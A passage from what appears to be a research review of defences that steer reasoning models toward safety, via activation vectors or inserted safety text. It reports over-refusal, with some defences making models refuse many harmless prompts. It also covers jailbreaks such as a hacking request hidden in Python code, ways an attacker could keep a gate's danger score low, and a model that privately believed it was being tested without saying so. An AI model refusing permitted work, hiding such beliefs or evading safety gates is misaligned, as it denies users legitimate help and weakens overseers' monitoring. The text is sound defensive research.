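Li and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 held-out prompts from the same sources as the centroids and on OOD2K, a second set from four other sources. The table gives the number of unsafe texts before and after steering. Accuracy is the average over BBH (hard reasoning puzzles), GSM8K (school-level maths word problems) and MMLU.

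| Model | Held-out, thinking | Held-out, answers | OOD2K, thinking | OOD2K, answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 551 → 390 | 587 → 489 | 336 → 158 | 425 → 342 | 55.2% → 49.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 354 → 197 | 360 → 203 | 598 → 370 | 632 → 348 | 74.4% → 72.7% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 237 → 54 | 212 → 161 | 322 → 120 | 314 → 163 | 63.0% → 54.4% |

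Every count of unsafe texts fell, including on the new sources, so the directions do not depend on the datasets used to compute the centroids. The 7B DeepSeek model did best, producing about 40% fewer unsafe texts while keeping nearly 98% of its accuracy.

In the held-out test, steering reduced MiMo's unsafe thinking by 77% but its unsafe answers by only 24%. After steering, MiMo gave 161 unsafe answers but wrote only 54 unsafe traces, so at least 107 of its 2,000 responses were escapes, meaning unsafe answers that followed thinking the judges scored as safe. At the 0.36% rate Li and colleagues measured in MiMo without steering, one would expect about seven. Steering made the model safer overall, but it also made the thinking a much worse guide to the answer. The 1.5B model shows the same pattern on OOD2K, where at least 184 responses were escapes after steering.

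The thinking may have become safer simply because there was less of it. Cyberey and Evans showed that a vector can make DeepSeek's distilled models skip or shorten their traces, which would lower the number of unsafe traces without making the answers much safer. Li and colleagues do not report trace lengths. They also stopped every output after 2,048 tokens, so some traces may never have reached an answer.

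Li and colleagues describe adding the vectors once, at the end of the prompt, to the output of the last layer. This affects only the choice of the next token, so the method as described does not steer the model while it thinks. If their code matches this description, the entire effect on thousands of responses comes from changing the first token of the trace.

That is more plausible than it sounds, since Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the opening sentence of a trace often determines whether DeepSeek's distilled models refuse. The steering is also strong. Li and colleagues multiply α by the length of the activation, so with α = 2 each open gate adds a vector twice as long as the activation. In the worked example, this would move the prompt to about (−3.3, 1), well beyond the safe centroid. A useful control would be to make the unsteered model begin with the same first token. If its responses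 became just as safe, the operator could supply that token instead of using the twenty directions.

The accuracy figures show that the gates open on some harmless problems. Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely next token, so steering should not change the answer to a problem on which every gate stays closed. The 1.5B model's BBH score fell from 53.6% to 38.4% with steering, so at least one gate opened on at least 15% of the problems. MiMo's GSM8K score fell by 13.3 points. Its MMLU score fell from 29.5% to 21.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it probably failed to give a usable answer to some questions.

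### Checking the signal during thinking

A gate that closes for good before the first thinking token cannot respond if the model talks itself into complying later. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCompass*, instead check for danger at various points in the trace. At each check, they run two short side branches from the text so far. One continues with a few safety-related tokens and the other with the same number of blank tokens. They take the last token's activation at the top layer of each branch and subtract:

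d = h(with safety tokens) − h(with blank tokens)

The blank branch cancels changes caused only by the longer text, so d should represent what the safety tokens add. The safety score is the cosine similarity between d and the current activation in the trace. A high score means that the model's state already resembles the one the safety tokens produce. For example, if d = (3, 4), an activation of (2, 1) scores 0.89 and one of (2, −1) scores 0.18. With a threshold of 0.5, only the second would trigger an intervention.

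When the score falls below the threshold, SafeCompass inserts a sentence into the trace, in the model's own voice, about assessing the ethics of the task if it involves harmful content. The model then continues thinking. SafeCompass uses the vector d only for scoring and never adds it to the activations, so this trial tests an internal danger signal but not activation steering.

In Zhang and colleagues' main example, the attacker hides a request for hacking instructions inside a Python function and asks the model to fill in its print statements. Without the defence, the model reasons that the topic is sensitive but the user only wants better print statements, and it writes out the attack. When the defence inserts its sentence, the model reconsiders and refuses. A gate that runs during thinking can respond to the model's bad argument once it appears, whereas a gate at the end of the prompt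 would have to trigger before the model had made it.

In tests with nine jailbreak methods, *SafeCompass* reports up to ten times fewer successful attacks. It also reports negligible over-refusal on OR-Bench. When the team compared interventions at different scores, inserting the sentence when the score was already above the threshold did not significantly improve safety. This is good evidence that the score identifies moments when intervention is needed.

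SafeCompass intervened in 18.54% of cases, a figure Zhang and colleagues use to explain why it worsens responses to harmless prompts so little. If the figure refers to harmless prompts, nearly one in five set off a false alarm, and the low over-refusal rate is due more to the wording of the inserted sentence than to the accuracy of the gate. An inserted sentence that begins with "if" leaves a model much freer to conclude that nothing is wrong than a refusal vector does.

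### Vectors for particular kinds of thinking

SafeCompass uses one general notion of safety, whereas Chacón Menke, Tan and Kamioka (2025), in *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought*, tried to separate the steps that make up a safe or unsafe line of thought. They collected traces from four reasoning models on about 500 harmful prompts and had Gemini 2.0 Flash label more than 50,000 sentences, using up to three of 20 labels for each. The labels include stating a legal concern, speculating about the user's motive, intending to refuse, and giving details of a harmful method.

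For each behaviour and layer, Chacón Menke and colleagues averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence and took the difference in means between sentences with and without the behaviour. These vectors come from thinking tokens, so a defender who adds them during thinking doesn't need them to transfer from prompt tokens, as a prompt vector must. They also found that vectors built from all four models' sentences detected behaviours better than vectors built from only the target model's sentences. This suggests that these models represent the behaviours similarly, though all four are related and two are distilled from the same teacher.

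The labels show which behaviours a defender might want to encourage. Answers were 1.36 standard deviations less harmful when the trace contained an intention to refuse, and 1.45 when it contained a suggestion of a safe alternative. The difference was only 0.42 for traces that stated a safety concern and 0.32 for those that stated a legal concern. This fits the awareness-compliance gap, in which noticing a problem does much less to prevent harm than deciding to act on it. These are only correlations, however, and the refusal is often already settled by the time a safe alternative appears in the trace.

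The labels also show that models rarely state an intention to comply with a harmful request before complying, so a gate should not wait for such a statement. Only 168 sentences expressed this intention, while 7,221 gave harmful details.

The evidence that the vectors change behaviour is thin. Chacón Menke and colleagues added them at layers 13 to 15 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, usually with α between 1 and 2, and showed results for one prompt that had originally led to a harmful response. With different vectors, they got the model to flag the prompt as harmful, raise legal concerns, question the user's motives, state an intention to refuse or suggest a safe alternative. They do not report a success rate over many prompts or how the steering affects accuracy. They also warn that the steering may have to continue over several sentences before the text changes, and that a larger α can make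 the text incoherent.

The same vectors are weaker detectors at the start of the trace. When a user asked for a gift for a ten-year-old who loves science and nature, the "flag prompt as harmful" vector matched the model's first thinking tokens, and the match then faded. This also happened consistently on other harmless prompts. Chacón Menke and colleagues think the model may be screening the request. A gate that used this vector on the first few tokens would raise false alarms, but one that waited would miss the part of the trace where intervention seems to matter most in this model.

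*HarmThoughts* (2026), a later benchmark of harmful behaviour in thinking traces, also includes vectors for individual behaviours, but makes each one by contrasting a behaviour with all the other labelled ones. This should remove more of what the behaviours share, such as a dangerous topic, from the vectors.

### Steering towards a constructive alternative

All the defences so far aim for a refusal or a generally safer response. ALTSTEER, which Kwon and colleagues tested only on chat models, aims for a refusal with an explanation and a safe alternative for the user. It uses two vectors. The refusal vector is the difference between harmful prompts that the model refused and those it answered. The alternative vector is the difference between refusals with and without an explanation for the same requests, with any component along the refusal vector removed.

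The operator changes the two strengths as the model writes. At token i, out of a maximum of T = 512,

refusal strength = a × (1 − √(i/T))

alternative strength = b × (1 + √(i/T))

For Llama-3.1-8B, a is 1.5 and b is 1.0, so the strengths are 1.5 and 1.0 at the first token, 0.75 and 1.5 at token 128, and 0 and 2.0 at the end. The model starts by refusing and then moves on to the alternative.

Across four sets of harmful requests, ALTSTEER raised the share of Llama's responses that offered a safe alternative from 22.4% to 61.1%. Unsafe alternatives also rose, from about 2% to about 13% of all responses, because a model that continues after refusing has more chances to reveal something harmful. Qwen2.5-7B already offered safe alternatives 84.3% of the time, and ALTSTEER left that almost unchanged at 83.1%.

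The gate opens when the activation at the last prompt token points along the refusal vector, on average over all layers:

score = average over layers of cos(h, refusal vector), with steering if score > 0

The gate opens when the score is positive, which means that the model is already leaning towards refusal. It will tend to stay closed when the model is about to answer a harmful prompt, which is when a defence against jailbreaks needs to steer. Consistent with this, ALTSTEER changed Llama's refusal rates by no more than 1.2 percentage points on any of the four sets, and the refusals it improves would mostly have happened anyway.

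Using it on a reasoning model would also require a new schedule. With T = 512, the refusal push would fade to nothing early in a long trace, before the model began its answer. The operator could restart the count when thinking ends, but then neither vector would affect the thinking.

### What a mistaken gate costs

Kwon and colleagues also measured how much the earlier gated methods worsened responses to harmless prompts. The XSTest columns give the share of that benchmark's harmless prompts that the model answered, so higher is better.

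| Method | Llama-3.1, GSM8K | Llama-3.1, XSTest | Qwen2.5, GSM8K | Qwen2.5, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 93.6% | 82.9% | 96.8% |
| CAST | 0.4% | 87.6% | 1.1% | 93.2% |
| AdaSteer | 71.8% | 94.4% | 7.4% | 90.4% |
| SafeSwitch | 73.8% | 78.8% | 82.1% | 74.4% |
| ALTSTEER | 74.3% | 93.6% | 83.2% | 95.2% |

With CAST, Llama went from solving three quarters of the maths problems to almost none, so the gate must have opened on nearly every problem the model could otherwise solve. Kwon and colleagues had used a standard search to find the layer and threshold that best separated one set of harmful and harmless prompts, and the threshold did not carry over to maths. CAST's original developers might have chosen better settings, but the result shows that a gate can fail badly on a kind of prompt that was absent from its tuning data.

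SafeSwitch failed differently. It hardly affected maths accuracy but made both models refuse many more harmless questions that sound dangerous. Maths accuracy doesn't measure these refusals, and Li and colleagues report only general accuracy for their own method, so their 7B model's good result doesn't show how often it refuses harmless questions, such as a shopkeeper's question about shoplifting.

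The share of steered prompts that are harmful also depends on how common harmful prompts are. On Llama, ALTSTEER's gate opened on 76.5% of harmful prompts, and 95.9% of the prompts that opened it were harmful. But about 39% of the test prompts were harmful, far more than most services would receive. The figures imply that the gate opened on about 2% of harmless prompts. If 100 out of 10,000 prompts were harmful, it would open on about 77 of those and about 210 harmless ones, so nearly three quarters of the steered prompts would be harmless.

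An operator can make the gate harder to open, but it will then miss more attacks. *GAPS* (2026), which gates individual neurons at every generation step, assumes that the wanted and unwanted concepts are equally likely. The paper suggests that an operator who expects mostly harmless use could lower the assumed probability of the unwanted concept, but leaves this for future work. Reading more layers may also help. When Kwon and colleagues read only the layer they steered, the gate opened on almost every prompt in Qwen2.5. When they averaged over all layers, 98.9% of the prompts that opened the gate were harmful, but it missed about a fifth of harmful prompts.

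The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the operator does next. If a gate were nearly perfect, the operator would have little reason to steer, since they could stop the model and return a standard refusal. Steering is most useful when the signal is uncertain, because a moderately steered model can still answer a harmless question. None of these trials seems to have compared steering with an immediate refusal from the same gate, so they don't show how much steering contributes.

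### Attacks on the gate

An attacker who knows about a gate must get a harmful answer while keeping the danger score low. None of these trials appears to have included an attack designed to do both. The nine jailbreaks used on SafeCompass are a broad test of the whole defence, but an attack aimed at the model's refusals is not designed to keep the score low.

Some of the gates look easy to evade. If Li and colleagues' gate uses the first eight prompt tokens, an attacker could begin with a harmless sentence. ALTSTEER's gate depends on the refusal signal, which some jailbreaks already suppress in chat models even though they weren't designed to evade a gate. The harmfulness signal is probably a safer basis, since Zhao and colleagues found it more durable.

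SafeCompass would be harder to attack, because the attacker would have to control the score at several points in a trace that the model writes. But anyone with the model's weights could compute the same score and search for prompts that keep it high. Until someone tries this, reported attack success rates for gated defences apply only to attackers who don't adapt to the gate.

Steering could also make the detection of danger more reliable. *Bleeding Pathways* links successful jailbreaks to hidden states in which harmful and harmless content are hard to tell apart. Its defence, DEEPALIGN, reverses the usual order of detecting first and steering second. It steers halfway through the response to increase the separation, so that the model can keep detecting harm as it writes. This reduced the success of nine jailbreaks to near zero or minimal levels.

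### How developers use internal signals

Developers use activations for safety mainly to monitor models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) described how Anthropic's interpretability team had turned towards monitoring and investigating the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that written thinking is becoming a less complete record of models' reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's thinking is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If harmful reasoning shows up less often in the text, a gate that triggers steering will have to rely more on activations.

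Lindsey writes that the concern about written thinking makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect activations directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that translates activations into text. One copy of the model describes an activation, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and the team trains both to make the reconstruction accurate. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

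A description of this kind could trigger steering, but an operator would still have to choose a vector and a strength. Shone and Dunlap (2026) offer one way to get both the detector and the vector without training either in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. In open-weight models, they found that individual neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. The vectors these neurons write to the residual stream steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did. This is still laboratory work, and no developer appears to have reported using gated steering to defend a reasoning model in production.

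## Comparison trials that insert safety text into the thinking trace

A defender can also influence a reasoning model's thinking by pausing the model, adding text to its trace, and letting it continue as if it had written the text itself. SafeCompass does this when a signal in the activations looks dangerous, but other defences do it without reading or changing activations. If these other defences work as well as steering, there is little reason to extract a vector, choose a layer and tune α.

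### "Wait, think safely"

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeThink, a defence for reasoning models that accept images as well as text. After each reasoning step, a separate safety classifier (Llama Guard 3) scores the trace so far from −1 to 1. If the score is below 0, SafeThink discards the step, inserts "Wait, think safely", and samples three candidate replacements.

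To choose the phrase, the team had GPT-4 propose short corrections to unsafe traces, then measured how often each one led to a safe next step and how much it disturbed the model's usual output. Phrases containing "safely" raised the safety scores to the threshold, but "Wait, think again" did not. When the team resampled without inserting any text, even the safest of 20 candidate steps scored below the threshold.

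The trial covered six open models and four sets of jailbreaks, some of which hide the request inside an image. GPT-4 judged both the trace and the answer, and an attack counted as successful if any of three responses was harmful. For R1-Onevision on the Hades benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 69.1% to 5.7%. Across five of the models, the average rate fell from 44.0% to 5.3%, while accuracy on MathVista, a set of maths problems with pictures, stayed at 63.5%.

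These gains are large, but MathVista problems rarely sound dangerous, and Ghosal and colleagues do not appear to report how often the models refused harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Too many interventions can also damage reasoning. Raising the threshold to 0.3 lowered R1-Onevision's accuracy from 65.0% to 61.4%. As with gated steering, the operator could instead stop the response when the score drops.

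Ghosal and colleagues examined how long the operator has to keep intervening by allowing insertions only during the first few steps and varying the cutoff. In the three models they tested, attack success fell steeply and levelled off within three steps. This fits Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that the opening sentence often determines the outcome in DeepSeek's distilled models. Ghosal and colleagues' experiment shows that early intervention is enough, but not that late intervention fails, because every condition started at the first step.

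### Three other ways to use text

*SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) compared early and late safety text. Its method makes "Let's think about safety first" the opening words of the trace. One version fine-tunes the model to write this phrase on harmful prompts, and a zero-shot version inserts it on every prompt without training. The zero-shot version cut the harmfulness score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on StrongREJECT prompts from 49.2 to 14.8. A similar reminder at the end of the trace lowered the score only to about 45, which is 30.4 points higher than with the early phrase. In the distilled Llama 8B model, the late reminder was 18.1 points worse than the early one.

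SafeRemind, from Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, waits until the model seems sure of itself. At the end of each line of the trace, the operator computes the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities p:

H = −Σ p log p

If the entropy H of the model's token probabilities is below 0.5, the operator inserts a reminder, such as a question about whether the request violates safety policies. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on two tokens give an entropy of 0.33 and trigger a reminder, while an even split gives 0.69 and does not.

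The idea came from the models' own traces. Questions of this kind were common before safe answers and nearly absent before unsafe ones, and entropy just before them averaged 1.30, compared with 1.45 to 1.55 before other kinds of text. Kim and colleagues interpret low entropy as the point where the model commits to a course. The small difference is weak evidence for this, especially as the threshold they use is far below any of these averages. The trigger did reduce over-refusal. A distilled Qwen 7B model refused 19.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts with the trigger, compared with 31.6% when a reminder was always inserted in its thinking. But the share of safe answers on JailbreakBench also fell, from 100% to 90%, so the benefit may come from intervening less often rather than from choosing the right moment. There is some reason to suspect this from experiments that edited reasoning models'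 traces to change other behaviours, such as blackmail in a test scenario, where inserting text at random positions generally worked better than replacing phrases picked out by a detector.

*Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025) introduces periodic self-reflection (PSR), a method for chat models that leaves no reminder in the generated text. Every 32 tokens, the operator asks the model in a side query whether the text so far is harmful or harmless. If "harmful" is the more likely reply, the operator deletes the text back to the last checkpoint that passed and samples again. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this reduced the attack success rate from 77.5% to 5.9%.

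### An independent test on four models

Ri and colleagues ran PSR, SafeRemind and zero-shot SafePath on the four models from their probe study. They used the same harmful prompts, plus 2,885 harmless ones. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the over-refusal rate.

| Model | No defence | PSR | SafeRemind | SafePath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% / 6.0% | 86.9% / 6.1% | 80.8% / 11.0% | 68.2% / 13.5% |
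| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% / 21.2% | 38.0% / 43.5% | 32.5% / 44.9% | 30.7% / 49.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% / 38.5% | 32.7% / 70.6% | 33.3% / 70.4% | 31.9% / 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% / 44.9% | 29.8% / 42.7% | 21.3% / 49.2% | 22.5% / 48.8% |

No method lowered both harmful compliance and refusals of harmless prompts in any model. In ten of the twelve combinations of method and model, harmful compliance fell but refusals of harmless prompts rose. On Olmo, SafePath more than halved the attack success rate, but the model then refused almost half of the harmless prompts. Phi with SafePath refused 71.9% of the harmless prompts and only 68.1% of the harmful ones.

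Ri and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly push models towards over-refusal. That is clearly right for Phi, but Olmo also got better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Without a defence, it refused 29.4% of harmful prompts and 21.2% of harmless ones, a gap of 8.2 points. SafePath widened the gap to 20.2 points and SafeRemind to 22.6. The gap can widen somewhat just because a model that refuses few prompts starts to refuse more, but under a standard signal-detection model it would reach at most about 10 points if Olmo's ability to discriminate had not changed. SafePath also widened Qwen's gap, from 7.1 to 18.3 points, while the gap in GPT-OSS-20B hardly changed. The inserted text therefore did more than make Olmo and Qwen refuse indiscriminately, though few operators would accept Olmo's over-refusal rate.

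Two of the methods also differed from their original versions. Ri and colleagues allowed PSR at most four rounds of reflection per prompt. If every check counts as a round, PSR stopped checking after the first 128 tokens of thinking, often before anything harmful could appear, which might explain why it didn't help Qwen. Their SafeRemind inserted up to three reminders instead of one, and did so when entropy dropped suddenly instead of using a fixed threshold. They closely replicated only SafePath, which has almost nothing to configure.

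### Whether the text suppresses deliberation

Ri and colleagues also repeated their analysis of changes of stance with each defence in place. On Olmo, SafePath reduced the changes from 1.43 to 0.56 per trace, and the meaningful ones, which shifted the final answers, from 0.19 to 0.03. Across all methods and models, 22 of the 24 counts fell. They argue that if the inserted text had made the models deliberate, more changes would have affected the answer. They had already found that models rarely depart from the stance they take early in a trace, so in their view the text simply gives the model a cautious opening to complete.

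The over-refusal rates support this view better than the stance counts do. If a model concludes in the second sentence of its trace that a request is dangerous and keeps that conclusion, the trace contains no changes of stance, whether the conclusion was a reflex or a good judgement. A change also can't be meaningful once nearly all the answers agree. Any early intervention that settles the outcome, correctly or not, will therefore lower both counts.

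The best reply comes from an experiment by Jeung and colleagues, who fine-tuned the distilled Llama model to start with different phrases on harmful prompts. Lower harmfulness scores indicate safer behavior.

| Opening phrase | Harmfulness on BeaverTails | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.2 | 90.4% |
| "Let's think about safety first" | 7.7 | 84.0% |
| "I think it's a harmful request" | 2.7 | 47.6% |
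| "I can't answer this question for safety reasons" | 2.0 | 75.8% |

In one example, all three fine-tuned models wrongly began their responses to a currency conversion problem with their safety phrases. The one trained on "Let's think about safety first" went on to solve it, while the other two refused. A model can evidently still treat a request as fine after a neutral reminder, which suggests that the text does more than trigger refusal.

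Kim and colleagues' results partly agree with this. On JailbreakBench, SafeRemind raised the distilled Qwen 7B model's share of safe answers from 53% to 90%, while the model's MATH-500 score fell by 2.2 points. But refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 4.4% to 19.2%, and Kim and colleagues counted refusals by keyword, which misses many refusals by reasoning models. XSTest is also fairly easy. Without a defence, Ri and colleagues' four models refused between 1% and 11% of its harmless prompts, whereas GPT-OSS-20B refused 58% of the harder ones in OR-Bench. So a reminder can have little effect on a model's mathematics performance and still make it more likely to refuse borderline requests.

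### What a vector adds over a sentence

A vector allows finer control of strength because α can take any value, positive or negative. Text can be adjusted only in coarser steps, such as the number of reminders. When Kim and colleagues allowed up to four reminders instead of one, the share of safe answers rose to 97% and over-refusal rose to 24.4%. The effects of wording can also be hard to predict. Among Jeung and colleagues' opening phrases, calling a request harmful damaged mathematics performance more than refusing outright. However, text keeps the model within ordinary language, while a large α can push activations outside their normal range.

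Inserting text is also easier to deploy than activation steering. SafePath only requires writing the first words of the trace, and SafeRemind also needs token probabilities. Activation steering requires access to the residual stream, which a company has for its own models but its customers usually lack.

An inserted sentence is visible in the trace, which helps an auditor work out why the model refused if the operator records which words were inserted. Without that record, a monitor might take "Wait, think safely" as evidence that the model detected the danger on its own. PSR avoids this problem by keeping its questions out of the trace, but the reader then cannot see what the operator deleted. A steering vector adds no text, so the whole trace looks like the model's own reasoning.

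Because the model reads the inserted sentence, it can argue with it or misread it. In one of Ghosal and colleagues' examples, a model with SafePath's opening was asked how to hide a malicious payload in a file. It thought about "safety" by looking for a file type that would not raise suspicion. With SafeThink, the model responded to the first insertion by wondering whether the payload was a metaphor, and it declined the same request only after a second. Models similarly resist edits meant to make them comply. When DeepSeek R1 was reasoning towards refusing to help with insurance fraud, an edit replaced its refusal with a promise to help, but it reconsidered and refused anyway. It complied only after a second edit.

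Vectors partly share this problem, since the original trace counteracted much of the steering in Yang and colleagues' experiment. But an operator can keep applying a vector at every token, and the model has no sentence to rebut. That is an advantage for harmful requests but a drawback for harmless ones. A model that reads "think about safety" can answer that nothing is wrong and carry on, as SafePath's model did with the currency problem, whereas a refusal vector pushes toward refusal just as strongly whatever the model concludes.

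### The closest direct comparison

No published study seems to have compared a plain steering vector with inserted text on the same reasoning model, using the same harmful prompts and an over-refusal test. Kim and colleagues come closest, because one of their baselines is SafeInfer, a defence for chat models that adds a safety vector to the activations. These are their results for the distilled Qwen 7B model:

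| Defence | Safe answers, JailbreakBench | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 4.4% | 88.4% | 39.9% |
| SafeInfer | 66.0% | 2.8% | 51.6% | 22.7% |
| SafeRemind | 90.0% | 19.2% | 86.2% | 37.4% |

SafeInfer improved safety much less and severely impaired the model's reasoning. Its low refusal rate is also weak evidence in its favour, because a second classifier, Llama Guard 4, classified only 71.6% of its responses to the harmless prompts as safe, down from 96.4% without a defence.

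Kim and colleagues blame the damage on direct manipulation of the model's internal states, but at each token SafeInfer also subtracts the scores of a second model, fine-tuned to give harmful answers, from those of the model it protects. Either part could have caused the damage, so the result is weak evidence about vectors alone. Zheng and colleagues included text-only baselines in their Self-Guard trial, but they combined their vector with safety text and reported an F1 score instead of an over-refusal rate. A fair comparison would adjust α and the wording until the vector and the safety text caused the same over-refusal, and then measure attack success and reasoning accuracy.

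## Experiments that vary the position and strength of steering

Steering a reasoning model requires choosing a layer, a set of tokens, a strength and perhaps a gate that controls whether a vector is added. Most defence trials report only one combination of these settings. Li and colleagues also varied the settings one at a time for their multi-principle method, which adds a vector for each safety principle whose gate opens.

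### Strength, layer and gating

Li's team tested each setting with 20 prompts on DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 1.5B and 7B models, and counted a response as unsafe if a judge model scored its overall harm at least 4 out of 5. The best setting in both models was α = 2.0 at the last layer, with the gates active and steering applied once at the end of the prompt. The table gives the number of unsafe responses out of 20.

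| Setting | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 12 | 16 |
| Best setting | 3 | 8 |
| Best setting, but with all twenty directions always on | 11 | 11 |
| Best setting, but with pushes over the first eight generated tokens | 14 | 3 |

The strengths tested ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. Strengths below 2.0 had little or no effect, and 2.5 gave a smaller gain than 2.0. The sudden jump at 2.0 probably occurs because steering can directly change only the first token of the trace. With greedy decoding, the whole output stays identical until the steering is strong enough to change that token. Increasing the strength further has no effect until a third token replaces the second. For any one prompt, the sweep may therefore have compared only two or three opening tokens. If so, 2.0 is a poor guide to the right strength for another model, or for a layer whose output later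 tokens can attend to.

In the 1.5B model, always-on steering left 11 unsafe responses, while gated steering left 3. In the 7B model the difference was three prompts, which could easily be chance. The comparison changes the size of the total push as well as the gating. Gated steering adds only the directions whose gates open, while always-on steering adds all twenty at the same α. Even if the twenty directions were at right angles to each other, their sum would be √20 ≈ 4.5 times as long as one of them. Raising α from 2.0 to 2.5 had already reduced the benefit, so always-on steering may have failed because the total push was too large. Rescaling the sum of the twenty directions to the length of the gated push would test this explanation. The experiment also used prompts that mostly drew unsafe responses, so it does not measure how well the gates avoid steering on harmless prompts.

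The team compared steering at layers 7, 14, 21 and 27 (the last), all at α = 2.0. Steering the last layer worked best or tied for best in both models, and steering the 1.5B model at layer 7 produced one more unsafe response than no steering. But they had chosen α = 2.0 while steering the last layer. A change made at layer 7 passes through twenty more layers and may need to be much weaker, so the comparison was not a fair test of the earlier layers.

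With 20 prompts, each response changes the result by five percentage points, and choosing the best of many settings on such a small set exaggerates that setting's benefit. In the 1.5B model, the chosen setting cut unsafe responses by 75% on these prompts, but it cut unsafe answers by only 17% to 20% in the main test. The different prompts and scoring rule may explain part of that gap. The gap was smaller for the 7B model, with a 50% cut on these prompts and a 44% to 45% cut in the main test.

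### One push and repeated pushes

For the position test, Li and colleagues repeated the push over the first two, four or eight generated tokens, weakening it by 10% at each token. In the 1.5B model, unsafe responses rose from 3 with a single push to 6, 10 and 14 with two, four and eight. In the 7B model, eight pushes left only 3 unsafe responses, the lowest count for that model in the table. The researchers rejected this setting after reading the outputs and finding repetitive, off-topic or otherwise degenerate text, which the judge may have scored as safe because it contained nothing usable.

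At α = 2.0 the added vector is larger than the activation, so at the last layer it influences the next token more than the context does. Adding nearly the same vector at eight tokens in a row favours the same few words each time, which explains the repetition.

The best setting therefore steers no thinking token and shapes the thinking only through the opening of the trace. This agrees with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that inserting safety text in the first few steps is enough. This trial is the most detailed of its kind, but it provides little evidence about steering throughout a trace because its longest test covered only eight tokens.

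A simple model shows why thousands of pushes differ from one. Suppose each push disturbs the model's state by an amount u, and a share ρ of any disturbance survives from one token to the next. After n tokens,

single push: u × ρⁿ

repeated push: u × (1 − ρⁿ) / (1 − ρ)

With u = 1 and ρ = 0.99, a single push fades to 0.37 after 100 tokens, while repeated pushes build up to 63. After 1,000 tokens, the single push is close to zero and the repeated pushes have levelled off at 100. To keep the disturbance from repeated pushes as small as that from a single push, the operator would have to divide α by 100.

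The effect of a push need not fade in the text as it does in the activations. If a single push changes the opening sentence, that sentence stays in the context for the rest of the response. Repeated pushes keep adding to the disturbance even after the text has become cautious. A real model is not linear, and ρ surely varies between directions and layers, so the figures only illustrate the difference.

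Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, give a more general argument for short interventions. Their method, prefix steering, applies an existing vector over a short span starting at the last prompt token. Across four models and five tasks, steering even a single token often kept much of the control that steering every token gave, and it preserved general abilities better. It also controlled the format of a final answer that came after a stretch of reasoning.

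Zhu and Zhu explain how altering one token can act like adding an instruction. An attention head outputs a weighted average of the values of earlier tokens. If the last prompt token has weight 1 and value 2, and the rest of the context has weight 4 and value 1, adding an instruction token with weight 3 and value 6 makes the output (4 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 3 × 6) / 8 = 3. Steering can produce the same output without the new token by changing the last prompt token's weight to 4 and its value to 5, since (4 × 1 + 4 × 5) / 8 is also 3. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, there is a vector that exactly reproduces the added instruction's effect for one head at one position. At other positions, the match becomes less accurate as the head's query differs more from the one they built the vector for. Steering more tokens generally makes a match harder to maintain.

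The argument applies only to layers whose output later tokens attend to, so it cannot explain steering at the last layer. Formatting is also easier to steer than refusal, because a model's reasoning often leads it to answer a harmful request, while there is no reason for it to lead the model away from a particular format.

Steering at intervals lies between one push and thousands. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, wanted reasoning models to stop rechecking answers that were already right. The method adds a fixed vector N at every paragraph break in the thinking after the first 256 tokens:

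h′ = h + α‖h‖N

N has length 1, so at α = 1 the added vector is as long as the activation. At this strength, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 45.8% fewer tokens on GSM8K's school-level problems and lost only 0.82 percentage points of accuracy. On the harder MATH-500 problems, it wrote 31.3% fewer tokens and lost 3.05 points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points at every model size, including Qwen3-235B. A reasoning model can evidently still solve easy problems when it is steered strongly many times during its thinking, but testing only on easy problems would have missed most of the loss in accuracy.

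Some of that loss comes from the vector's intended effect, because a model that checks its work less will miss more errors. But at full strength, the 1.7B model also switched into Chinese in 37% of its runs on hard problems, which looks more like general disruption.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) complicates the idea that damage depends on the number of steered tokens. Its experiments used different maximum strengths for different positions:

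| Steered tokens | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

The maximum strength tested was the same for steering all output tokens as for steering one prompt token, but 10 to 16 times lower for steering the whole prompt. If the effects of steering each token added up, steering all output tokens should also have needed a far lower maximum than steering one prompt token. Distorting how the model reads the question may do more damage than steadily steering its answer. These maximums are the ends of the ranges tested, not measured breaking points, and they do not come from long thinking traces.

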